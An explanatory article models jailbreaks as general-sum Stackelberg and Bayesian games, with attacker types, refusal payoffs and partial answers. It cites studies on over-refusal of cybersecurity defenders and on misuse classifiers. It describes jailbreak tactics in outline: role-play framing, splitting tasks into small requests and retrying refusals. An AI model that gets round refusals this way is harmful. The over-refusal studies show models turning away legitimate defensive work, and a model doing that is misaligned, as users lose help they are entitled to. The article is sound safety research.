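# Jailbreak games with general-sum payoffs and several types of attacker

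## What a jailbreak game is

A jailbreak game is a mathematical model of the contest between the company that runs a language model and the people who try to get forbidden help from it. The company, or defender, decides which requests the language model will refuse. The attackers decide whether to try to get round those refusals, and how. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a way to work out which refusals serve the defender best once attackers have adapted to them. In the simplest versions, every attacker wants the same thing and refusing has no downside. A richer version counts the help that honest users lose as a downside of refusing, and its attackers can be curious people, criminals or researchers looking for weaknesses.

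### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first draft of rules for how its models should behave, uses shoplifting as an example. The model should decline to give a user tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should list shoplifting methods for a user who runs a small shop and wants to know what to look out for. OpenAI marks "I can't help with that" as the wrong reply to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper's request is dual-use, meaning that the answer is useful both to people with legitimate purposes and to people who mean harm. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use tips on deterring theft to steal.

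Turning the shopkeeper away would be an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a benign user's legitimate request. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), for example, defines it as rejecting benign queries that superficially resemble harmful ones. A model might over-refuse in this narrower sense when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, but it could avoid the mistake by reading more carefully. Careful reading helps much less with the shopkeeper's request, because a thief could type the same sentence. This difficulty is the starting point for *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that holds the task roughly constant while varying the user's intent. It treats a choice between refusing and complying as too coarse for dual-use requests.

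A thief who types the shopkeeper's sentence has attempted a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. This is about the mildest kind. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, describe attackers who hide a harmful request inside a hypothetical scenario or an elaborate role-play. But even the mild kind is hard to stop. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves, and that some people make such claims to jailbreak it.

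The defender's strategy is a refusal policy, which sets the probability that the model refuses each request, answers it in part or answers it in full. The policy uses probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got more than one type of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer).

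Part of that spread came from changing the temperature, which ordinary chat users do not do. With the temperature held at 1.0 and only the seed varying, about 13–24% of requests still drew mixed responses. Noise in the AI judge that labelled the responses accounts for some of the remaining spread. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over to those models, but the more basic finding that a refusal can have a probability between zero and one probably does.

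### Players, payoffs and best responses

A mathematical game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. In a jailbreak game, the defender can refuse, answer in part or answer in full, and an attacker can try a jailbreak or give up. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability.

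A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, such as refusing a given request 70% of the time. Larsen's models behaved as if they were playing a mixed strategy, although there is no sign that anyone chose the probabilities on purpose.

A player's best response is a strategy that gives at least as high an expected payoff as any other, given the other players' strategies. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

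In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Han and Zhu's game is zero-sum because a successful jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also models the contest with malicious users as zero-sum, but it scores helpfulness to benign users separately, because a defender that refuses everything is perfectly safe and also useless.

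In a general-sum game, the players' gains and losses need not cancel. This seems more realistic than assuming they always do. A curious user who talks a model into writing a rude poem gains some amusement and does the provider almost no harm. A fraudster who gives up after a string of refusals has wasted an evening without anyone else gaining from the lost time.

### What a player gains by committing first

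In a general-sum game, unlike in a zero-sum game, a player can sometimes do much better by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm with one rival profits from fixing its output first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and responds.

The standard illustration comes from Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 paper *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

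| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Top gives the leader more than bottom whatever the follower does (2 against 1 on the left, 4 against 3 on the right), so the leader plays top. The follower can work this out and plays left, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Top-left is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

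If the leader commits to bottom, the follower's best response becomes playing right, and the leader gets 3. This works only because the leader can't switch afterwards. If the leader had only promised to play bottom, it would want to switch to top once the follower had played right, to get 4. A follower who foresaw the switch would have stayed on the left.

The leader does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it plays top with probability $p$. The follower then expects $p$ from playing left and $1-p$ from playing right, so right is a best response as long as $p$ is at most one half. While the follower plays right, the leader expects $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which grows with $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the follower plays left and the leader expects $1 + p$, which is at most 2. The leader therefore does best by playing top with probability one half, which gives it an expected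 payoff of 3.5.

When the leader plays top exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower chooses right. By convention, ties break in the leader's favour. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) adopts the same rule. The convention has little effect on the payoff the leader can achieve. If the leader plays top 49% of the time, the follower strictly prefers right (0.51 against 0.49) and the leader gets 3.49. At 49.9% the leader gets 3.499. Without the convention there would be no best commitment, because the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to one half.

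Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can always do at least as well as in the best Nash equilibrium, by committing to the strategy played there. A leader restricted to pure strategies has no such guarantee. For example, if a guard commits to watching one of two doors, the burglar will use the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment earns exactly what the Nash equilibrium earns, so the increase from 2 to 3.5 is possible only because the players' interests partly overlap.

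Randomising also helps only when the follower can see the leader's long-run probabilities but not the particular draw. A follower who saw each draw in the example above would answer top with left and bottom with right. The even mix would give the leader 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from committing to bottom.

### Airport patrols, types and priors

An early use of these ideas was at Los Angeles International Airport. The police there could not watch every road and terminal at once, and anyone planning an attack could study their routine to find a gap. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that began randomising the schedules of the airport's vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and of its dog patrols that November. The police, as the leader, committed to a probability for each possible arrangement of checkpoints,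 with more weight on places where an attack would do more damage. The model assumed that an attacker would learn those probabilities before choosing a road.

Pita and colleagues promise only the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, provided the payoffs are accurate. They report very positive feedback from the police after a six-month trial, but that feedback does not show that the schedules deterred anyone.

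Researchers now call such models security games. In the compact version in Conitzer's *Open problem* (2026), the defender spreads a limited number of resources over a list of targets, the attacker picks one target, and each side's payoff depends on whether that target was protected. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) ranks the deployed systems among the most successful applications of game theory. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote that survey, also worked on ARMOR, so the team was partly judging its own work.

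The airport police also did not know what type of attacker they faced. Serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals want different things and will take different risks. Pita and colleagues therefore gave each type its own payoffs and its own probability, and these probabilities together form the prior. An attacker knows his or her own type, but the defender knows only the prior and must commit to a single strategy against all types. A Stackelberg game with this feature is called a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

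The leader's best strategy can depend on the prior, meaning the share of each type of follower, even when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose some followers in the two-by-two game are stubborn and always play left, because left pays them 1 and right pays them 0 whatever the leader does. The even mix earns the leader 3.5 against the original followers but only 1.5 against the stubborn ones, while always playing top earns 2. If 20% of followers are stubborn, the even mix earns 3.1 on average (80% of 3.5 plus 20% of 1.5), which is still well above 2. If 80% are stubborn, it earns 1.9, so the leader should always play top and stop trying to influence followers. The switch comes when three quarters of followers are stubborn.

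Anthropic asks Claude to consider both the mix of users and the stakes, as in a Bayesian game but without the algebra. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the example of 1,000 users who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, the facts are easy to find, and the few who mean harm would gain little, so Claude can tell them what not to mix and why. Some other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could misuse the answer. With others, Claude should help even if most users mean harm, because they can do little damage or because everyone else benefits a lot.

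A defender can also do without a prior. La Malfa and colleagues require safety against every malicious type, however rare, in their main analysis and leave a Bayesian version to an appendix. The worst-case approach works even when nobody knows the mix of users, but it lets a very rare attacker determine the policy for everybody.

### A deployed model as a commitment

A language model in public use closely resembles a leader's commitment. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the weights and configuration behind a model ID (the name software uses to call a particular model) do not change, and an updated version gets a new ID. Anyone with access can send the model repeated requests and note what it refuses. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic's constitution likewise describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

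The airport comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also relies on safeguards outside the model, and a provider can adjust a filter or suspend an account without releasing a new model. Han and Zhu use the word "leader" on a much shorter timescale. In each round of a conversation, the defender commits to one reply, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. Their version suits the study of a single long conversation, but the airport is a better comparison for a refusal policy that stays in place for weeks or months and applies to many different people.

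A user who meets a refusal can usually ask again, whereas an attacker who drives into an airport checkpoint may not get a second chance. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, and each try is independent of the last, someone who tries ten times will get an answer about 65% of the time. Larsen raises the same worry about attackers who exploit random sampling. Random refusals can therefore deter people only to the extent that each extra try takes time or money or risks the loss of an account.

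The other difference is what constrains the defender. The Los Angeles police randomised because they had too few officers to cover every road. A provider has no such shortage, since its model can refuse every request. Refusing everything is a bad policy only because the shopkeeper and other benign users would lose the model's help.

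## Putting costs on jailbreaks and refusals

### When refusing is free

In the simplest jailbreak games, a defender that refuses everything cannot lose. In Han and Zhu's game, only a jailbreak gives the defender a payoff below 0, and no outcome gives it more than 0. One branch of their example begins with a user who asks for a fun fact and gets one, which earns the defender 0, the same as a refusal would have. Refusing every request is therefore an optimal strategy.

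Paying the defender for useful answers does not always solve the problem. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, analyse Self-RedTeam, a training method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The game is zero-sum, and each response gives the defender a score between −1 and 1. The analysis assumes that an unsafe response scores −1, that a safe response scores 0 or more, and that a refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the prompt was. A good answer to a harmless question can therefore earn something. Even so, always refusing can be the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium:

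1. A defender that always refuses scores 0 against every attacker.
2. No attacker can push that score below 0, so anything the attacker does is a best response.
3. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe response scores above 0, such as plainly harmful requests. Answering can then earn the defender 0 at most and may cost it 1, so always refusing is a best response too.
4. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

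The argument assumes that the attacker sends only hopeless prompts. To justify this, the paper keeps the attacker close to a reference attacker that concentrates on such prompts. It proves that if two attackers differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of prompts, the defender's expected score against them differs by at most $2\delta$. This bound alone does not make refusal a best response, because an attacker that sent harmless questions 2% of the time would let a helpful defender score up to 0.02, which is more than 0. The paper therefore also requires that the attacker leave the defender no way to score above 0. Without that requirement, always refusing is only nearly optimal, although a gain of 0.02 might be too small to lead training away from it.

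The same game has a much better equilibrium, in which the defender acts as an oracle that gives nothing harmful in response to malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible. An attacker facing the oracle does best by sending only malicious prompts, and the oracle also scores 0 on those. The oracle and the defender that always refuses therefore earn the same score on every prompt they receive, so training on these scores does not favor the oracle. This happens because the attacker picks all the prompts. Real shopkeepers send their questions whether or not doing so helps an attacker, so a realistic payoff has to include requests that the attacker does not choose.

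In practice, Self-RedTeam did not lead to constant refusal. On XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied 98.4% of the time before training and 96.8% after. The equilibrium result describes what the payoffs permit, but training may stop well before reaching that outcome.

In the October 2026 paper *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues extend the result to conversations of many turns. The defender loses 1 if the conversation as a whole does harm and 0 otherwise. Their Proposition 6.1 assumes only that a conversation made up entirely of refusals does no harm. This is a mild assumption, since a model that refuses everything gives an attacker nothing it can use. A defender that always refuses then scores 0, the highest possible payoff, against every attacker. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by switching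 strategies. Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium strategy against any attacker, with no condition on which prompts the attacker sends.

### Harm avoided minus helpfulness lost

The defender needs a payoff that falls when benign users lose help. Take one kind of request, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods, and define four quantities:

- $q$ is the share of people sending the request who mean harm, so $1-q$ is the share of benign users.
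- $h$ is the average harm that a full answer adds when the sender means harm.
- $b$ is the average benefit of a full answer to a benign user.
- $r$ is the probability that the model refuses.

Compared with a model that answers everybody, the defender's expected payoff per request is

$$U(r) = r\,q\,h - r\,(1-q)\,b.$$

The first term is the harm avoided and the second is the helpfulness lost. Measuring from a model that refuses everybody would only add a constant and would not change the best policy. The second term also makes the game general-sum, because refusing a shopkeeper loses helpfulness without benefiting any attacker.

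Harm and benefit must be measured in the same unit, and a convenient one is the value of an ordinary answer to an ordinary benign user. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a shopkeeper and helping a thief does 10 units of harm (both numbers are invented). If a fraction $q$ of askers are thieves, refusing is better when $10q$ exceeds $1-q$, which means more than one asker in eleven is a thief. In general, if answering a benign user has benefit $b$ and helping an attacker does harm $h$, refusing is better when $q/(1-q)$ exceeds $b/h$.

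If nobody reacted to the policy, $U$ would be linear in $r$, and the best choice would be to refuse always or never. But some attackers give up as refusals become more likely, and others reword the request and try again, depending on their gains and costs. Both $q$ and the number of attempts then change with $r$, so the best refusal probability can lie between zero and one.

### Setting a price or setting a limit

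A developer who measures harm and help in the same unit is in effect maximising the model's helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the number of harmful answers it gives. The developer has to choose $\lambda$, the number of benign refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. In the formula above, $\lambda$ is $h/b$.

Results from *Reflections and Fragments* show how much can depend on this number. La Malfa and colleagues trained defenders against multi-turn attacks and tested them on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign prompts. The attack success rate against a Qwen model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and benign refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

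If 1% of all requests are attacks, the Qwen training adds about 65 benign refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, and the Gemma training adds about 176. A developer with a $\lambda$ of 100 would keep the trained Qwen and discard the trained Gemma. If half of all requests were attacks, the ratios would be about 0.7 and 1.8, and the same developer would keep both. These figures are rough because Gemma's benign refusals varied a lot between saved versions of the model, and the benign prompts in a jailbreak benchmark may not resemble ordinary traffic.

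A developer who does not want to put a number on harm can instead limit how many failures to allow. La Malfa and colleagues allow none. Among the defenders that never fail against any attacker, they look for the one that gives the most help to the benign user it serves worst. The developer still has to decide what counts as a failure and where to set the limit. This approach suits harms so large that any value of $\lambda$ would look arbitrary.

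For dual-use requests, a limit of zero is too strict. The same paper proves that a defender that never fails must refuse any message that could come from either a benign user who needs an answer or an attacker for whom any answer completes a harmful plan, if it cannot tell which of them sent it. Since a thief can send the same message as the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper must be refused too. If the shopkeeper's helpfulness is 0 under every policy that meets the limit, the worst-served user always gets 0, so all these policies tie on the objective and refusing everything is again among the best. A developer could avoid the tie by averaging over benign users or by allowing a few failures.

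The paper's results for imperfect monitors help with the second option. Suppose a monitor checks each message and lets an unsafe one through with probability at most $\delta_{FN}$. The chance that any unsafe message gets through in a conversation of $N$ turns is then at most $N\delta_{FN}$, so an error rate of 0.1% over 20 turns gives at most 2%. If the monitor wrongly blocks a useful message with probability at most $\delta_{FP}$, the defender keeps at least a share $1-\delta_{FP}$ of its helpfulness, provided helpfulness adds up turn by turn.

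Both error rates are worst cases over all possible conversations, which makes them hard to measure. La Malfa and colleagues construct a monitor whose average error can be made arbitrarily small but which misses one particular attack every time. An attacker who discovers this attack is certain to succeed. A developer therefore cannot get a guarantee by putting an error rate measured on ordinary traffic into the formula for $N\delta_{FN}$.

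If users' behaviour is fixed, the model can randomise, and the developer averages over benign users, then the best policy under any given limit is also a best policy under the weighted sum for some value of $\lambda$. Choosing a limit therefore implies a value of $\lambda$, and it seems worth working out that value before settling on the limit. The two approaches respond differently when circumstances change. If attacks become ten times rarer, a developer with a fixed $\lambda$ should refuse less, whereas a cap on the share of attacks that succeed stays the same.

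### What refusals cost benign users

To estimate the second term of the payoff, a developer needs to know how often the model refuses benign users and how much each refused user loses. The refusal rate is easier to measure, and it varies greatly with who is asking and what they ask for.

Many providers run classifiers that look for misuse in users' messages or the model's replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses on its Claude models. After each response, Claude follows a short added instruction to judge whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers partly measure agreement between two AI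 classifiers, because the method was compared with another classifier.

The flag comes after the response, so a false positive doesn't deny anyone an answer. But suppose a provider refused on the basis of such flags, and one conversation in 1,000 was harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, the provider would stop 78 of the 100 harmful ones and, at the 1% false positive rate, 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, or about 13 benign conversations for every harmful one. Refusing would do more harm than good under the invented shoplifting numbers, where a harmful answer does ten times as much harm as a benign answer does good, but it could easily be worthwhile for serious cyberattacks.

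Providers also publish how many attacks their classifiers stop. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure belongs in the first term of the payoff and doesn't measure the second.

Complaints from users suggest that the cost is higher in particular professions. *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that security specialists were objecting to Fable 5's filters within a day of its release in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the startup Tolmo, said that asking for secure code triggered the filter, but he thought it reasonable to start strict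 and relax the rules later. Starting strict fits the payoff formula if a developer is very unsure of $h$ at launch and expects to learn more.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for actual refusal rates among legitimate security workers. Its 2,390 prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from somebody with a legitimate defensive job to do. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about reading logs.

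The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Judging by the overall refusal rate, only about one prompt in twenty contained such words, and those prompts may also have asked for different things. In a cleaner comparison, Campbell and colleagues took requests in which students said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, and removed those statements. The refusal rate dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. Access programmes that verify users' identities try to replace such claims with stronger evidence.

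The study's models are two years old, and the June complaints are only anecdotal evidence that newer ones behave similarly. The 12.2% includes flat refusals, suggestions to consult a professional, and vague answers without usable detail. A student who gets a vague answer probably loses less than $b$, so multiplying the whole 12.2% by $b$ would overstate the loss.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested newer models, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Their simulated users want help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd, wrongly applied or imposed by somebody with no right to impose them, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The study included no ordinary safe prompts. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, including some that raised no separate safety concern. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5%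 of cases but often still declined to help.

The 75.4% figure comes from synthetic cases designed to force a choice between helping and refusing, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. It does show that measuring lost helpfulness first requires a moral judgement. A developer who thinks a model should never help break a rule would set $b$ at zero for these requests and count no loss. Pattison and colleagues filtered out cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, so zero is hard to justify for the cases that remain.

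### Harm beyond what attackers could do anyway

The harm $h$ in the formula is the harm that an answer adds. An attacker who meets a refusal can search the web, ask an acquaintance or try another model. If he then succeeds anyway, the refusal avoided nothing. A simple way to write this is

$$h = (s_1 - s_0)\,D,$$

where $s_1$ is the attacker's chance of success with the model's answer, $s_0$ is the chance with the best alternative, and $D$ is the damage if the attack succeeds. Suppose the 10 units of harm from shoplifting advice assumed a thief with no other source, and that a thief with a search engine would do nine tenths as well. Then $h$ falls to 1, and refusing pays only if more than half of the people asking are thieves.

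Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, break the estimate into parts that experts can grade. Their rating of how harmful the completed attack would be corresponds to $D$. To judge how much an answer raises the chance of success, they combine the portion of the attack that the model would carry out with the expertise that the work requires. Against these risks they weigh how much the answer would improve somebody's security and how often legitimate users make such requests. The experts ignore what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues describe the grades as structured expert judgement and leave each organisation to choose its own balance between risk and benefit.

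For cyberattacks, the most important alternative is probably an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Nobody controls who uses such a model, and its safeguards are easy to bypass. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had already estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

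The gap depends on the skill. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind on general benchmarks. A developer who used that figure for cyber tasks would probably underestimate the harm its own model could add.

Browser makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, which gives attackers a hint about where the hole is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model that helped with the same job would do little more than save time and money for an attacker who has the money and skill to run GLM-5.3, but it would add much more for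 an attacker who has neither.

If only the newest closed model can do a task and the gap stays at six to seven months, refusing the task keeps the ability away from attackers for about half a year. After that, the added harm drops towards zero. AISI, the UK institute, describes the gap as preparation time, in which people who protect computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools.

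This makes over-refusal in security work especially harmful. The preparation time is useful only if defenders can get help from the closed models, but the models in Campbell and colleagues' study refused defenders most often when they tried to harden a system. During the half-year after a release, both $h$ and $b$ are at their highest for the same requests. A policy that refuses everyone delays attackers but also prevents defenders from using much of that time to prepare.

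Subtracting the attacker's alternatives is difficult because an average score on a cyber index may hide particular attacks that open-weight models still cannot carry out, or have long been able to. The same subtraction applies to $b$, because a refused benign user can download a model too. Campbell and colleagues argue that this option is worth less to people protecting systems, since their organisations tend to require models with safety training, while attackers can use any model.

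Another problem arises when the attacker's alternative is another company's closed model. Suppose two providers could each help with an attack, and each treats the other as the attacker's alternative. Both calculate that answering adds no harm, so both answer, although the attack would have failed if both had refused. It seems safer to subtract only the harm an attacker could do with help that can't be withdrawn, such as open-weight models and published information. A rival's closed model is different because the rival might also start refusing, and if both providers treat each other's help as fixed, each has a reason to keep answering.

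### Partial answers as a third action

Many replies fall between a refusal and a full answer. A model could tell the shopkeeper which goods thieves prefer and how to lay out the shelves, while leaving out how thieves defeat security tags. To include such replies, let $p_a$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$ (a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal), and let $h_a$ and $b_a$ be the added harm and the benefit that follow from it. The payoff becomes

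$$U = \sum_a p_a\big[q\,(h-h_a) - (1-q)\,(b-b_a)\big].$$

The bracket is zero for a full answer, because $h_a = h$ and $b_a = b$. For a refusal, $h_a = b_a = 0$, which gives back the earlier formula. In the shoplifting example, where a full answer does 10 units of harm, suppose the partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit and 30% of the harm.

| Reply | Harm if a thief asks | Benefit if a shopkeeper asks | Best when the share of thieves is |
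| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 10 | 1 | below 2.8% |
| Partial answer | 3 | 0.8 | 2.8% to 21% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | above 21% |

Without the partial answer, the model would answer in full when thieves make up at most 9% of those asking, and refuse when they make up more. Adding the partial answer helps shopkeepers when thieves are fairly common and reduces harm when they are fairly rare. A partial answer is worth having whenever it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. One that kept 80% of both would never beat the better of a full answer and a refusal.

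In cybersecurity, Linder and colleagues grade how much a model contributes to an attack, and their grades suggest which parts of a request to decline. In their example, a user asks a model to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses. The scan alone contributes minimally to an attack. Writing code that exploits the weaknesses contributes meaningfully, and finding targets on the internet and running the code against them comes close to automating the whole attack. A model that receives all of these requests in one message could do the scan and decline the rest. The code's owner would still get most of what they need, while an attacker would still have to do the main technical work.

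The harm from a partial answer includes any later harm it leads to. Han and Zhu give the defender a "redirect" action, which declines the request and offers a safer tip. In their example, the attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot, gets a redirection, and then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. If the model answers that question, the redirection has only delayed the jailbreak. In the shoplifting example, suppose a thief who receives the partial answer has a probability $f$ of extracting the rest with follow-up questions. The harm from the partial answer then rises from 3 to $3 + 7f$, and once $f$ passes about 71%, the partial answer is no longer the best reply, whatever share of the people asking are thieves. Attackers can also split a task into small requests from the start, so that a series of partial answers adds up to a full one.

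Anthropic has used another kind of partial answer, which comes from a weaker model. InternetUA reports that when Fable 5's filters flagged a request at launch, the system switched to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was only a month old, so it was probably still much more helpful for cyber tasks than anything an attacker could download. By Epoch AI's estimate, a fallback model more than seven months old would add much less harm, because attackers could already get something comparable elsewhere. It would also be less useful to benign users, although the difference might be small for routine jobs such as checking code for common mistakes.

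## Describing the attackers and writing down the game

Whether someone tries to get round a refusal depends on what they would gain and how much effort and expense the attempt would take. A bored teenager may give up after one refusal, while someone planning a fraud may keep trying. A jailbreak game therefore sorts attackers into types, such as curious users, criminals and researchers. Three numbers describe each type: the gain from a successful jailbreak, the effort and expense of an attempt, and the loss that a success causes the defender, including any harm to other people.

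Unlike the defender's loss, an attacker's gain and cost can be in any unit, such as hours or dollars, because the attacker compares them only with each other.

### What attackers want and what an attempt costs them

Curious users want to be amused or to see what a model will do. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. A chatbot had refused a request from about 350 of them, and roughly two thirds of those had tried to get the answer anyway. They did so to test the chatbot's limits (129 people), for entertainment (121) or to find specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason.

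The people who wanted specific information are hard to classify. Some may have meant harm, but one respondent wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were doing nothing wrong. That person was closer to a benign user than to an attacker, so the defender should want their second try to work. The survey dates from mid-2024 and relies on what people were willing to admit, so it is better evidence that harmless motives are common than that criminal ones are rare.

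A curious user usually has to spend some time on an attempt. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who had attacked language models, most of them out of curiosity or for fun. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Not all of that time lowers the attacker's payoff, since one interviewee described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something they had never meant to try. The interviewees were also unusually keen, because the researchers looked for people who were active in online discussions of jailbreaks, so a casual user would probably give up sooner.

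A curious user who succeeds tends to do little damage. One interviewee argued that a rude reply hardly matters if only the person who provoked it sees it.

Criminals mostly want money. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026 and read several thousand threads closely. Forum users mainly used language models for fraud, harassment and money-making schemes with low returns, such as mass-produced e-books that might bring in a few hundred dollars a week. Many also wanted ordinary coding help, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

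An attempt seems to take this group more effort than it used to. Since late 2024, forum users have complained that working jailbreaks are hard to find and usually last between a few days and a week. Some switched to models they could run on their own computers, which were slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for beginners. Their data is less informative about organised gangs and governments, which don't do their planning on these forums. Anyone with a very profitable method also has a reason to keep quiet, so the criminals with the most to gain are probably missing from the evidence.

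A criminal's gain can be tiny compared with the harm to the victim. In 2023, one forum seller offered fake nude images of real people for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

For other crimes, a successful jailbreak may add little harm. AISI ran more than 20,000 tests of how much 14 language models would help with fraud. It rated 88.5% of the responses low on actionability, and 67.5% low on how much they improved on the information from a basic web search. But many of those responses were refusals, so the ratings understate what a fraudster gets from a successful jailbreak.

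Researchers look for weaknesses because it is their job, because they want it to become their job, or because a good find earns them a reputation. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of attack prompts. Some wanted to record jailbreaks that ordinary users had come up with, and others to fill technical or regulatory gaps. A researcher may spend longer on an attempt than a curious user does, but probably gains more relative to the effort.

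The defender usually cannot tell which type has sent a request. Campbell and colleagues note that intruders and the people trying to remove them can both ask how a trick for keeping access to a computer works. Without other evidence about the sender, the defender has to refuse everyone with the same probability.

### Why a reported jailbreak can help the defender

When a researcher reports a jailbreak, the defender gets a chance to fix the weakness before a criminal finds it. Suppose a criminal's success does 500 units of harm, and each report has a 4% chance of preventing one such success. A report is then worth 20 units on average, minus the cost of the fix. If the researcher does nothing harmful with the answer, the defender is better off when the researcher succeeds.

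The 4% is invented, and the real value of a report could be low for dual-use requests. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues find that practitioners tend to overlook the context of a conversation and who the user is, which are what distinguish a shopkeeper from a thief. A clumsy fix can also do damage, because a defender that responds to a report by refusing the whole category more often will refuse more legitimate requests.

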